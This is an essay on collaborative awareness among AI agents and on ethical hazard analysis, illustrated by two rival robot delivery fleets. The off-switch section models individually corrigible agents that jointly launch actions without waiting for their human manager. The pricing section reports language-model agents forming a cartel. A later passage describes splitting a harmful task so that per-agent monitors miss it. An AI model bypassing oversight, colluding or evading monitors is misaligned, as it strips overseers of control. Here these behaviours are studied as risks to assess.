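# Collaborative awareness among AI agents: its benefits, its risks, and how to map ethical hazards before deployment

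## What collaborative awareness is, and what counts as an ethical hazard

Collaborative awareness is the selective sharing of relevant states between artificial agents so that they can coordinate. An agent, in this sense, is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out towards a goal. A state is a piece of information that the agent holds about itself or the world, such as its position, its plan or its confidence in a sensor reading. Deroy, Bacciu and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Awareness Across Domain-Specific Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the idea as an answer to a practical problem. Companies build specialised machines that run on different software and represent space in different ways, and these machines then end up in the same warehouse, hospital or street. Vehicles and drones from different manufacturers may collide simply because they have no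 way to coordinate. (The same authors also argue that linking specialised systems is a better bet than building one general intelligence.)

The problem extends beyond robots to language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model connected to tools. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents are taking on more tasks in shared codebases and markets, and interactions among agents could come to outnumber those that involve a person.

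### Two fleets on the same streets

To test the definitions, suppose two courier firms, Alder and Rowan, deliver groceries and prescriptions from local shops to people's doors. Each firm runs forty pavement robots in the same town. A robot steers itself with its own cameras and map, but its firm's dispatcher, a language-model agent, assigns its orders and sets its route. The dispatcher also writes to customers and can message the other firm's dispatcher. A human controller at each firm monitors the fleet and can stop it.

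The firms compete for the same shops and bought their robots from different makers, and nobody is in charge of both fleets. A controller at Alder can order its robots to share their positions with each other, but sharing between Alder and Rowan happens only if there is an agreement or the dispatchers start doing it by themselves. The framework in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government, covers deployments of this kind, in which agents meet across organisational boundaries.

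### How it differs from consciousness

Many people use "awareness" as a synonym for consciousness, so Deroy and colleagues distinguish the two. On their reading, most theories hold that consciousness integrates information within a single organism so that the organism can settle on one course of action. When two robots from rival firms need to get past each other, integrating information within each robot isn't enough, because it passes no information between them.

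Conscious experience is private, in that only the subject has direct access to it, whereas agents with collaborative awareness hold a shared state that all of them can access in the same way. Suppose Alder's robots have found a dug-up pavement in the north of the town and Rowan's have found a burst water main in the south. When the fleets pool their reports, they get a map of obstructions that neither had before. Deroy and colleagues, who discuss a swarm of robots on a factory floor, call this kind of awareness an emergent property because it does not reduce to any one robot's picture of the space. "Emergent" is a strong word for what may, in a simple case, be two lists added together, but all the robots can still access the combined information in the same way.

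In their account, consciousness is also continuous. It depends on wakefulness and on what the senses take in, but a waking person does not switch it on for a particular encounter. Sharing between machines, by contrast, can be transient. An Alder robot and a Rowan robot that approach the same crossing might exchange positions and intended paths, pass each other and break off contact within a few seconds.

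Sharing can also be selective. The dominant theories treat consciousness as unified, but a machine can share different information with different recipients. It might send spatial information to a nearby system, energy levels to its controller, and confidence to other systems or users. This is in some tension with the claim of equal access, because a customer who sees only an arrival time doesn't have the controller's access. The two claims are consistent if equal access applies only among the parties to each shared state, not to everything the fleet records.

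The premise about what consciousness is for is open to dispute. Della Santina, Hernandez Corbato and colleagues (2024), in *Awareness in robotics*, describe a related research project, SYMBIOTIK, that follows the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey in treating awareness as strongly social, because people have long lived in groups and had to predict and manipulate one another. On that view, coordinating with others is much more central to awareness. But the definition of collaborative awareness holds either way, because ordinary software can send a position over a radio link without anyone having to decide whether it feels anything. Conversely, patients with locked-in syndrome can lose the ability to report their states and still be conscious. So the presence or absence of collaborative awareness is not evidence about whether a machine is conscious.

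### Where the idea comes from

Deroy and colleagues wrote as members of EMERGE, short for "Emergent awareness from minimal collectives". According to LMU Munich's *EMERGE*, the European Union funded the project from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2026. The universities of Pisa, Delft and Bristol took part with LMU Munich and Da Vinci Labs in France. The funding came through "Awareness Inside", a call for proposals that opened in June 2021. According to the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder challenge*, the funder preferred the word "awareness" because, in its view, a concept of consciousness centred on the human individual gets in the way of treating awareness as a measurable feature of any complex system. Applicants had to offer a concept of awareness that applied beyond humans, show that it added something to a real technology, and work out how to engineer it, including the ethical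 and regulatory limits.

The eight projects that won funding did not agree on what awareness was. ASTOUND, which set out to build a chatbot, mostly used "awareness" and "artificial consciousness" interchangeably. Della Santina and colleagues place EMERGE at the opposite end, as directly opposed to equating the two.

EMERGE describes collaborative awareness as "a representation of shared existence, environment and goals" (*Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*, on CORDIS, the EU's database of research results). The agents start with limited abilities and no common language, and the representation has to arise from their interactions. In most existing systems, by contrast, a central computer gathers the information and sends out commands. Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues (2024), in *EMERGE*, planned to try this approach on a squid-like soft robot with add-on tentacles, a warehouse swarm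 (a large group of robots whose joint behaviour arises from their interactions), and collaborative robots from different companies that fill shop shelves together.

The shelf-filling robots exchange no information directly and can learn about each other only by sensing. EMERGE's term is therefore broader than the definition of Deroy and colleagues, in which agents pass states to one another, and readers can easily confuse the two meanings. The project also had ethical aims from the beginning, and CORDIS's *Teamwork makes the dream work* lists them as moral responsibility, vulnerabilities and trust.

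Both build on an older idea, situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley described in 1988 as perceiving the relevant features of one's environment, interpreting their significance and anticipating how they might change. In aviation, the term also covers how a team maintains a shared understanding of its situation. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) points out that nobody who uses the term this way means that the team has an experience of its own.

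Meertens and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "awareness". It can mean a standing capacity, which is what a system can reliably register, store and use in pursuit of its goals across varied conditions. A thermostat lacks this capacity because it reacts to temperature but cannot adapt the reaction or combine it with other information. Awareness can also mean a temporary state that a system enters at a particular time. They use the first sense and describe the capacity by a profile along several dimensions instead of a single score. The 2024 definition combines the two senses, describing a capacity for sharing that agents exercise only when they need to coordinate. Alder's robots, for example, might be able to share positions with any robot in range but share nothing on an empty street. Someone looking for hazards needs both senses, because a firm can test the capacity before launch,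 but any harm will come from a specific exchange, in a specific place, with specific people nearby.

### Sharing, modelling and detecting

Saying that agents "know about each other" can refer to three things, which don't always occur together. An agent shares information when it makes one of its states available to another agent. It models another agent when it builds a representation that predicts what the other will do, wants or believes. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys ways of doing this. An agent detects another when it registers only that the other exists. For example, a Rowan robot whose camera picks out a moving box with Alder's logo has detected an agent, but it may be unable to predict where the box is going.

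An agent can model another agent without its cooperation. Suppose Alder's dispatcher logs where its robots encounter Rowan's. After a month, the dispatcher could infer which shops Rowan serves and at what hours Rowan runs short of robots, even though Rowan has shared nothing. A rule that forbids the two dispatchers to exchange business data would not prevent this inference, and neither would a safeguard that only monitors the messages between them.

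Sharing does not require anyone to tell the agents about each other. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), the experimenters gave four language-model agents a common scratch store and never mentioned that other agents existed. Two of the four held complementary halves of one computation. Agents running on some models read and used each other's results anyway. With one model, coordination occurred in 50 of 50 trial worlds, but in only 1 of 50 when the experimenters removed an ordinary instruction to check the workspace again before submitting. A drop that large suggests that the exchange depended on a routine habit of looking in a folder rather than on any settled understanding of other agents. If Alder and Rowan both let their dispatchers write to a town-wide list of blocked pavements, the firms have opened a channel between the dispatchers, even if nobody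 thinks of the list that way.

Meertens and colleagues likewise treat monitoring other agents' mental states as an ability related to, but distinct from, a system's monitoring of its own processing. A fleet could be excellent at reporting its own confidence but very poor at predicting what another robot will do.

### Who could share what with whom

Deroy and colleagues suggest sharing information about space with other systems, about energy with controllers, and about confidence with systems or users. This is a starting point for the two fleets. The full list is longer because of the dispatchers and the competition between the firms, and most of its entries include a reason to withhold some information.

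| Who shares | With whom | States they could share | Reason for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Nearby robots of either firm | Position, speed, the next few metres of its path | Stored over weeks, positions show which doors a robot visits |
| Robot | Its own dispatcher and controller | Battery level, faults, load | A rival could learn when the fleet is weak |
| Robot or dispatcher | Customer | Arrival time, and confidence in it | A confident wrong estimate leaves someone waiting for medicine |
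| Dispatcher | The other firm's dispatcher | Blocked pavements, broken-down robots, crossings it plans to use | Prices, order volumes and customer lists would make it easy to divide up the market |
| Dispatcher | Its own controller | Current plan, doubts about it, a record of messages to the other firm | The volume may exceed what one person can read |
| Controller | Own dispatcher; the other firm's controller | Streets to avoid, priorities; accident reports | Firms may fear liability |
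| Customer | The firm that she ordered from | Address, access instructions, hours at home | She gave them to one firm, for one delivery |

The same state can be harmless in one row and harmful in another. For the next five seconds, the robot opposite needs to know a robot's position. If the rival dispatcher still has that position on record a month later, it is commercial intelligence and may also reveal something about somebody's health.

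### Hazard, harm and risk

The terms for such worries come from safety engineering by way of BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots. The first edition appeared in April 2016 and a second replaced it in March 2023, according to Standards.ie's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes BS 8611 as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics and quotes the 2016 definitions. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm occurs, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. These definitions are in Clause 3, and BSI (2023), the British standards body, lists Table 1 and Clauses 5 and 7 as the parts it updated, so the definitions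 are probably unchanged.

Suppose a woman has her prescriptions delivered by Rowan and her groceries by Alder. The two dispatchers have begun exchanging their robots' trails to keep the fleets from crowding the same doorways. Combined, the trails show that a pharmacy parcel reaches her flat every other Tuesday and that nobody answers the door on Thursdays. This pooled record is an ethical hazard. If she finds out, feels watched in her own home and stops ordering the medicine, that is an ethical harm, even though no robot has touched her. The ethical risk depends on how many trails the firms exchange, how much each one reveals and how long the firms keep them. If both dispatchers delete every trail after ten minutes, the hazard remains, but the risk is far smaller than if they keep the trails for a year.

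The definition of risk is a little awkward because it includes severity in a probability. Two robots that meet head-on and block a pavement may annoy people every day, while a leak of data about someone's medical deliveries may happen once in ten years and lead to her losing her job. The firms would want to treat these two hazards differently, but a single figure for each would not show which is frequent and which is severe.

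Blocked pavements also show that a failure to share information can be a hazard. If neither robot can signal to the other that it is about to reverse, a wheelchair user may have to go round them into the road. BSI counts physical hazards like this as ethical hazards too, but leaves their treatment to the safety standards. BS 8611 adds psychological and social hazards. Winfield and Winkle count 20 hazards and risks in its 2016 edition, under four headings (societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental). The societal ones include loss of trust, deception, infringement of privacy and loss of employment.

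Anthropomorphisation, the habit of treating a machine as if it were a person, is also on the list of societal hazards. It is in tension with one of the motives behind the "Awareness Inside" call, because the European Innovation Council cited an argument that people will not accept robots as trustworthy partners unless they can ascribe some form of awareness to them. A robot that seems aware may well earn more trust, whether or not it deserves it. A customer who tells a polite Rowan robot about her illness may not realise that a dispatcher stores the conversation. Winfield and Winkle describe the same problem with an imaginary robot teddy bear, where a child cannot tell whether the toy is running by itself or her parents are listening through it.

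In *EHAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024) look for ethical hazards in a home-assistance robot called Ari and judge them from the user's side. They hold that perceiving a hazard such as bias can be a harm even if the hazard never materialises. If people in the town believe that the two fleets pool their camera footage, some will avoid certain streets even if the firms don't pool it. Menon and colleagues also count a user who has forgotten about the monitoring as lacking informed consent. Consent is even weaker with two fleets, because Alder's customers have accepted Alder's terms but not Rowan's, and passers-by have accepted neither.

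The teddy bear and Ari are each a single robot in a single home, where an assessor can go through the robot's functions and ask what might go wrong. With the pooled trails, Alder's record of grocery deliveries and Rowan's record of its own rounds might each pass such an assessment. The hazard appears when the dispatchers combine the records, and neither firm would find it by examining its own fleet.

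## Arguments and models of what agents gain and risk by knowing about one another

### The case for linked specialists

Collaborative awareness was part of a larger argument about where AI development should go. Deroy and colleagues prefer linked, specialised systems to one general system because they expect the specialised ones to be more reliable, use less energy and be easier to govern.

Deroy and colleagues' most concrete argument is about governance. A regulator can decide where, when and for whom one particular use is acceptable, but it can't write sensible rules for a system whose uses nobody can list. Automated face recognition may be acceptable as an aid to customs officers, within strict limits, but they consider it a threat in a general system that also makes health, educational or military decisions. They add that biases are easier to trace and correct in a system with one job.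 The town where Alder and Rowan operate could require that a robot's camera software do nothing but detect obstacles. It would struggle to write a similar rule for Alder's dispatcher, which can attempt almost anything that involves text and a network connection.

Deroy and colleagues cite comparisons in which multipurpose generative models used significantly more energy than task-specific systems on the same tasks, even with the same number of parameters. But those comparisons don't include the energy used for coordination. If a specialist uses a tenth of the energy of a general model, a job that takes a dozen calls to specialists uses more energy than a single call to the general model. Deroy and colleagues concede that the savings have yet to be shown on complex, coordinated tasks. They also say the whole plan could fail if each system remains stuck in its own niche or if rival brands get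 in each other's way.

The reliability argument depended heavily on what language models could do in 2024. Deroy and colleagues granted that these models came closest to general competence, but thought they still needed fine-tuning for each domain and did less well on social and complex spatial problems. Improving a model on a new task could also make it worse at others. So their preference for specialists rested partly on an assumption about how quickly general models would improve.

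### How the argument has fared since 2024

Medicine is a good place to check the bet because doctors can choose between specialised and general tools. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared two clinical systems, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 test items. The general models did better. Newer general models also did better in the version that *Nature Medicine* published, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

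The result is contested. One reviewer in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) thought design flaws undermined the conclusions but allowed that the basic observation might be right. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, considers the effect on real patients the more critical question. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that experts rated OpenEvidence's answers to real queries from clinical practice above those of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The criteria included source quality and how easily a reader could verify the answer, both of which a benchmark score can miss.

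*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often outperformed general ones on the kinds of medical image they were trained for, but general models transferred better to rare kinds. Overall, the evidence supports using specialists for some jobs, but not the general claim that they are more reliable.

The two are also harder to tell apart now, since OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI run on large language models. Alder's and Rowan's dispatchers could be the same general model with different instructions, tools and permissions. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that the software around a model can turn it into a specialist in practice. They also expect demand for specialists to continue, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses often choose a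 cheaper one that is good enough.

That supports the forecast of Deroy and colleagues more than their argument about governance. A robot's obstacle detector cannot write to customers, but a dispatcher with a narrow role still has the abilities of the general model it runs on. Only its permissions and training keep it within that role.

Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, also question whether linked specialists are an alternative to general intelligence. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents that individually fall short of it. They call this a patchwork AGI. In their example, an agent that has to produce a financial report asks a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. None of the four could have produced the report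 alone. *Position* (2026) likewise presents systems of coordinated agents as a foreseeable route to AGI.

If they are right, a regulator could approve every specialist and end up with a general system that nobody has assessed. Whether they are right is very uncertain. Four agents that write a financial report are far from able to do everything people do, and Tomašev and colleagues say their framework concerns future networks, not existing ones. But the possibility weakens the assumption that a system made of narrow agents will itself be narrow.

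Linking agents doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate, either. Ko and Jin (2026), in *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?*, imagine everyday objects that pool what they observe about a teenager who is being bullied and is depressed. Together the objects might recognise a pattern that none could recognise alone. They might also raise a false alarm, act on a corrupted report, or deadlock so that none of them acts.

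### Why confirmations never add up to certainty

Computer scientists have a precise account of one reason why agents that want to act together may fail to do so. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, arrange what a group can know in levels. The lowest is distributed knowledge, which follows from everything the members know between them, even if no member knows it individually. At a higher level, everyone knows the fact, and above that, everyone knows that everyone knows it. A fact is common knowledge when this continues without end.

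The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, illustrates why the difference matters. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses, so neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy might capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows it, so B sends a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B doesn't know that the confirmation got through. A can confirm the confirmation, and so on. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, but common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

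Halpern and Moses prove by induction that no number of messages is enough. The argument is easiest to follow backwards:

1. Suppose that some plan guarantees a joint attack, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. That number isn't zero, because B would then know nothing of the attack.
2. So there is a last message. Its sender attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
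3. The plan guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. The other general must therefore attack even if the last message is lost.
4. In that case, the last message wasn't needed and one fewer would have been enough, which contradicts the first step.

The generals can never attack, even on a night when every message gets through. Being more intelligent would not help them, because the obstacle is the unreliable channel.

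Suppose Alder and Rowan want to make a narrow lane one-way from noon. Traffic flows if both fleets switch, but if only one does, robots meet head-on and block the lane. If the connection between the dispatchers might fail at any moment, they could exchange confirmations all morning and still not be certain that both fleets will switch.

Common knowledge can be impossible to reach even when no messages are lost. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) considers a channel that always delivers within a time ε, but where the recipient can't tell exactly when a message was sent. After ε, the sender knows that the recipient has the message. Each further level of mutual knowledge takes another ε, so k levels take kε and common knowledge never arises, even if ε is a nanosecond. This is because a fact has to become common knowledge for everyone at the same instant. If both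 sides share a clock and the message carries its sending time, they reach common knowledge ε after it is sent, because both know it must have arrived by then.

No two clocks agree perfectly, so people and machines that coordinate must be getting by with less than perfect simultaneity. Fagin and colleagues describe weaker requirements, such as acting within a short interval of each other, or eventually. If delivery within five seconds is guaranteed, Alder can switch as it sends the message and Rowan can switch on receipt. If delivery isn't guaranteed, the firms have to accept some risk. Suppose that Alder will switch at noon regardless, that it sends three copies of the message, and that each copy independently has a 10% chance of getting lost. Rowan then has a one in a thousand chance of missing all three. That risk is acceptable if a robot that meets another head-on backs out of the lane,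 but not if somebody could be hurt. Making a one-sided switch harmless is often better than adding another round of confirmations.

A shared record can help too. Halpern and Moses note that when processors base their knowledge on a common memory, the levels collapse into one, so whatever one processor knows is common knowledge. A town-wide list of lane closures comes close to this only if both dispatchers are known to read it before they act. If one dispatcher checks the list only once an hour, the other can't be sure it has seen a new closure.

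Even then, the dispatchers might understand the same entry differently. In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that shared awareness takes more than shared information, because the parties can interpret the same information in contradictory ways. If Alder marks a lane "closed" to mean that its own wide robots can't pass, Rowan's dispatcher may take it to mean that nothing can.

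### How watching each other helps cartels and partners

Agents that can see what others do can also punish them for it. A standard model of repeated price competition shows why this makes it easier to sustain collusion, here an agreement to keep prices high at customers' expense.

Suppose n firms offer the same delivery service at the same cost. Customers always choose the cheapest firm, and firms that tie for the lowest price split the customers equally. The firms set their prices simultaneously in each round, and the series of rounds has no fixed end. They value a pound of profit in the next round at δ pounds today, where δ lies between 0 and 1. δ is lower if the firms are impatient or if there may not be a next round. If they all charge the cartel's price, they earn a total profit of Π per round, so each earns Π/n.

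A firm that undercuts the others very slightly takes almost the whole Π, and continues to do so for k rounds until they notice. After that, everyone charges cost for ever and earns nothing. The firm therefore compares two sums:

- Staying in the cartel brings Π/n in every round, which is worth Π/n × 1/(1 − δ).
- Undercutting brings Π for k rounds and nothing afterwards, which is worth Π × (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ).

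Staying is at least as good if 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k. Rearranged, the cartel holds if δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/k).

| Number of firms | Threshold for δ if they notice after 1 round | Threshold for δ if they notice after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.904 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.974 |

With three firms and δ = 0.8, a cartel survives if the others notice undercutting after one round but fails if they take two, because the threshold for δ rises to 0.816. Dispatchers that read each other's price lists every minute would bring k close to its minimum. They would also shorten the rounds, which would move δ closer to 1 because there is little reason to discount profits only minutes away.

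The same reasoning applies to arrangements that benefit the public. Suppose Alder and Rowan take turns using the narrow lane. Each gets c per round while both keep to the arrangement, d while it takes the other's turns unnoticed, and p once the arrangement has broken down, where d > c > p. Neither gains by breaking the arrangement if δ^k ≥ (d − c)/(d − p). With c = 3, d = 4 and p = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.333 if the other side notices after one round and 0.760 if it takes four. The pricing condition is a special case of this formula, with c = Π/n, d = Π and p = 0.

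So a regulator that slows all mutual observation would also make it harder for the fleets to share the lane fairly. It would do better to let the dispatchers see each other's robots but not each other's order books. Prices are harder to hide from rivals, because customers have to see them and a rival can pose as a customer.

The condition determines when a cartel can last but doesn't predict whether one will form. Charging cost in every round is also stable, and the model doesn't explain how firms settle on a high price. It leaves out things that make real cartels fragile, such as new competitors, fines and differences in cost. Firms may also mistake an innocent fall in demand for cheating. Still, the worry isn't only theoretical, since *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that Claude models have formed cartels in a simulated market.

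### When five opinions are really one

Several agents can also check each other's judgement, but how much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose that five robots each judge whether a wheelchair can get past some roadworks. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.942

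If five robots are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. If they always make identical errors, accuracy stays at 80%. Most real groups will be somewhere in between. For example, if the five make the same judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half, the majority is right 87.1% of the time.

Correlated errors also make agreement misleading. If the errors are independent, all five robots are wrong only once in 3,125 cases, so a unanimous verdict is right 99.9% of the time. If the errors are identical, the verdict is always unanimous and is wrong one time in five. A controller who sees only that the five robots agree can't tell which case she is in.

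When agents share their verdicts, they can all make the same error instead of independent ones. If four robots see the first one's verdict and adopt it, the firm gets one independent opinion instead of five. Experimenters have observed this kind of conformity among language-model agents. The obvious remedy is for each robot to commit to its own verdict before it sees the others'. The robots can then share the evidence behind their verdicts, such as the measured width of the gap, so that the others can check it.

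This remedy does nothing about errors that come from a shared model. Tomašev and colleagues count it as an advantage that agents may be copies of one base model, because this reduces misalignment within the group. Anderson stresses the danger that something in a shared environment that misleads one copy may mislead them all at once. He recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the agents it oversees, ideally from a different family. Alder and Rowan bought their robots from different makers, but if both firms' dispatchers run on the same model, a misleading street notice could cause the same error in both.

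Agents that use different models may still make the same errors, since developers often train the models on much the same data and the same fog can obscure every camera. Agents that interpret the world differently are better at catching each other's errors, but they will find it harder to agree on what a term like "closed" means.

### Why safe members can make an unsafe group

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that two agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible together. A corrigible agent is willing to let people oversee it, correct it or shut it down. An assessor who tests two agents separately and finds that each accepts human correction therefore can't conclude that the pair will too.

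The starting point is an existing single-agent model, the off-switch game. The agent can act, wait for a human to approve or block the action, or switch itself off. It doesn't know how valuable the action is to the human. If the human never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as the other options, because she allows good actions and blocks bad ones. In the model she does make mistakes, and a parameter β measures how error-prone she is. If the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait as long as |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). It therefore acts or switches itself off without asking if it is confident enough in its own estimate (small σ) or doubts the human's judgement enough (large β).

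In their two-agent example, a firm has two advertising campaigns, one for each agent, and a single manager who can stop either. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager, or scrap it. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the result is worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table lists the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

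| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so both pass the individual test. But if both wait, agent 1 can do better by acting (0.41 rather than 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by acting too (0.10 rather than 0.03). The only stable outcome in which neither randomises is that both act, bypassing the manager. Each expects this to be worse than if both had waited, which would have given them about 0.4 each.

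Neither agent is hostile to the manager. Each acts first because, if it waits, she might mistakenly run only the other's campaign. They have this reason to act first only because the manager can make mistakes. If she always chose the best option available, an agent would never lose anything by waiting, whatever the other one did.

The result rests on several other assumptions. There are two agents and one human, who knows the true values but sometimes chooses badly. The agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which stay fixed. They have the same real interests, so the conflict comes entirely from their different expectations. An agent that chooses to act can override the manager's switch, which a well-designed system might prevent.

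If the value of the members' actions together is the sum of their separate values, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when every member is. Small departures from this sum can break that equivalence. For example, with σ and β equal to 1, an agent that expects 0.4 from its action is below the limit of 0.5 and waits. If doing both actions adds an extra 0.15, the agent's contribution once the other has acted rises to 0.55, and it no longer waits.

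It is unclear how often this would happen in real systems. The advertising agents were already very close to the limit on their own, at 0.48. Agrawal and colleagues report that the effect appears robustly across many ways of combining values, but their theorem proves only that such cases exist. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, which examines a related model, warns that formal results about corrigibility are highly sensitive to their assumptions and may not transfer to real systems. This caution applies to both reassuring and alarming results.

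Whether the agents could avoid the bad outcome by communicating depends on the game. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence systems that each get 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are stable, so a credible assurance that the other side will wait could be enough to get both to wait. In the advertising example, though, agent 1 would gain by breaking such a promise. Alder and Rowan are in a harder position than the advertising agents because the two dispatchers answer to different controllers with different interests. Agrawal and colleagues leave that case to future work and expect it to be more difficult.

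Dangerous abilities can likewise appear in a group without being present in any member. Anderson gives the example of someone splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, so that a monitor checking each agent separately detects nothing wrong. In the mathematical model of *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), better routing or a less noisy channel can trigger coordination across a whole population of agents without any change to the agents themselves. So if Alder and Rowan give their dispatchers a better way to exchange messages, they should test the two together again, even if neither dispatcher has changed.

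## Ethical concerns raised about societies of artificial agents

When two agents that each passed their safety tests together cause harm, it is hard to say who should be held responsible. The problem is older than artificial agents, because firms, courts and states also act through many members. Other concerns are about privacy, possible harm to the agents themselves, the conventions they settle on, and who bears the burdens. Some of these would arise even if Alder ran a single robot and no other firm had any, while others arise only when there are several agents.

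### Harm without a culprit

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, explains what philosophers call a responsibility gap using the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the legal proceedings held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List follows Johannes Himmelreich in saying that a gap exists if something that can act, but that we don't regard as responsible, causes a harm for which nobody else is fully responsible, but for which a person who had done the same thing would have been.

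List expects AI systems to produce such gaps, because they can cause harm even when their developers, owners, operators and regulators were all diligent. A single robot can do this, but a group can also make a joint decision that no member agrees with. Suppose three Alder robots report on some roadworks, and a fourth goes through if each of three questions gets a yes from a majority of them.

| | Is the gap wide enough? | Is the surface firm? | Is the way clear of people? | The robot's own verdict |
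|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Stay |
| Robot 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Stay |
| Robot 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Stay |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Go |

The fourth robot goes, although all three judged that it should stay. List cites similar formal results about human groups, and notes that it may then be implausible to hold the members responsible for what the group does. In this example, though, the obvious person to ask is whoever decided to count votes question by question. If Alder's engineers had counted the three verdicts instead, the robot would have stayed.

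The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term "distributed moral responsibility" for cases where the actions of several agents together produce a morally significant result. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, gives the example of a car driven jointly by a person and a built-in system. The driver misreads what the system is doing and the car hits a pedestrian, although neither the driver's actions nor the system's were wrong in themselves. Cañas places the fault in the design of the interaction. That works for a car, because a manufacturer designed the interaction, but nobody designed the one between Alder's dispatcher and Rowan's. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) argues that when agents trigger one another's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and system designers and is hard to attribute cleanly.

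### Whether the group itself can be responsible

In the ferry case, List would hold the company responsible, in addition to any of its staff. But he doesn't think every collection of agents can bear responsibility. A group agent has its own representation of the world, its own goals, and the ability to act on both. Firms and states plausibly qualify, because social scientists can't explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public project don't, because each person remains a separate agent.

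List says that being an agent doesn't by itself make an entity fit to be held responsible. The entity must also be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have access to the relevant information, and control its choice. He sees no reason in principle why software couldn't meet these conditions, but he didn't think existing systems did.

By this standard, Alder is a group agent, but the two fleets together are probably not, because an observer can explain everything the fleets do by the goals of each firm's dispatcher. That might change if the dispatchers set up a joint procedure for setting both fleets' goals. Group responsibility is therefore most useful for firms and tightly integrated swarms, but of little use for loosely connected agents with different owners, where it can be hardest to find a culprit.

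List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, and that an agreement to transfer liability plausibly fills a gap in responsibility only if there is an independent reason to hold the group responsible. List's fallback is strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they were not at fault. Strict liability seems the better option for Alder and Rowan. A law could make both firms liable for harm from exchanges between their fleets, and the firms could insure against it. Nobody would have to decide whether the fleets form a moral agent.

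Strict liability needs an owner, however. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers agents with no identifiable owner and recommends finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable. Such an agent would need its own money or insurance to compensate its victims. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether all versions of a machine should answer for what one of them did. They probably should when the aim is prevention. If Alder's dispatcher leaks an address because of a flaw in its model, it makes sense to withdraw every copy that has the flaw, but that doesn't mean the other copies did anything wrong.

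### The reply that there are no gaps

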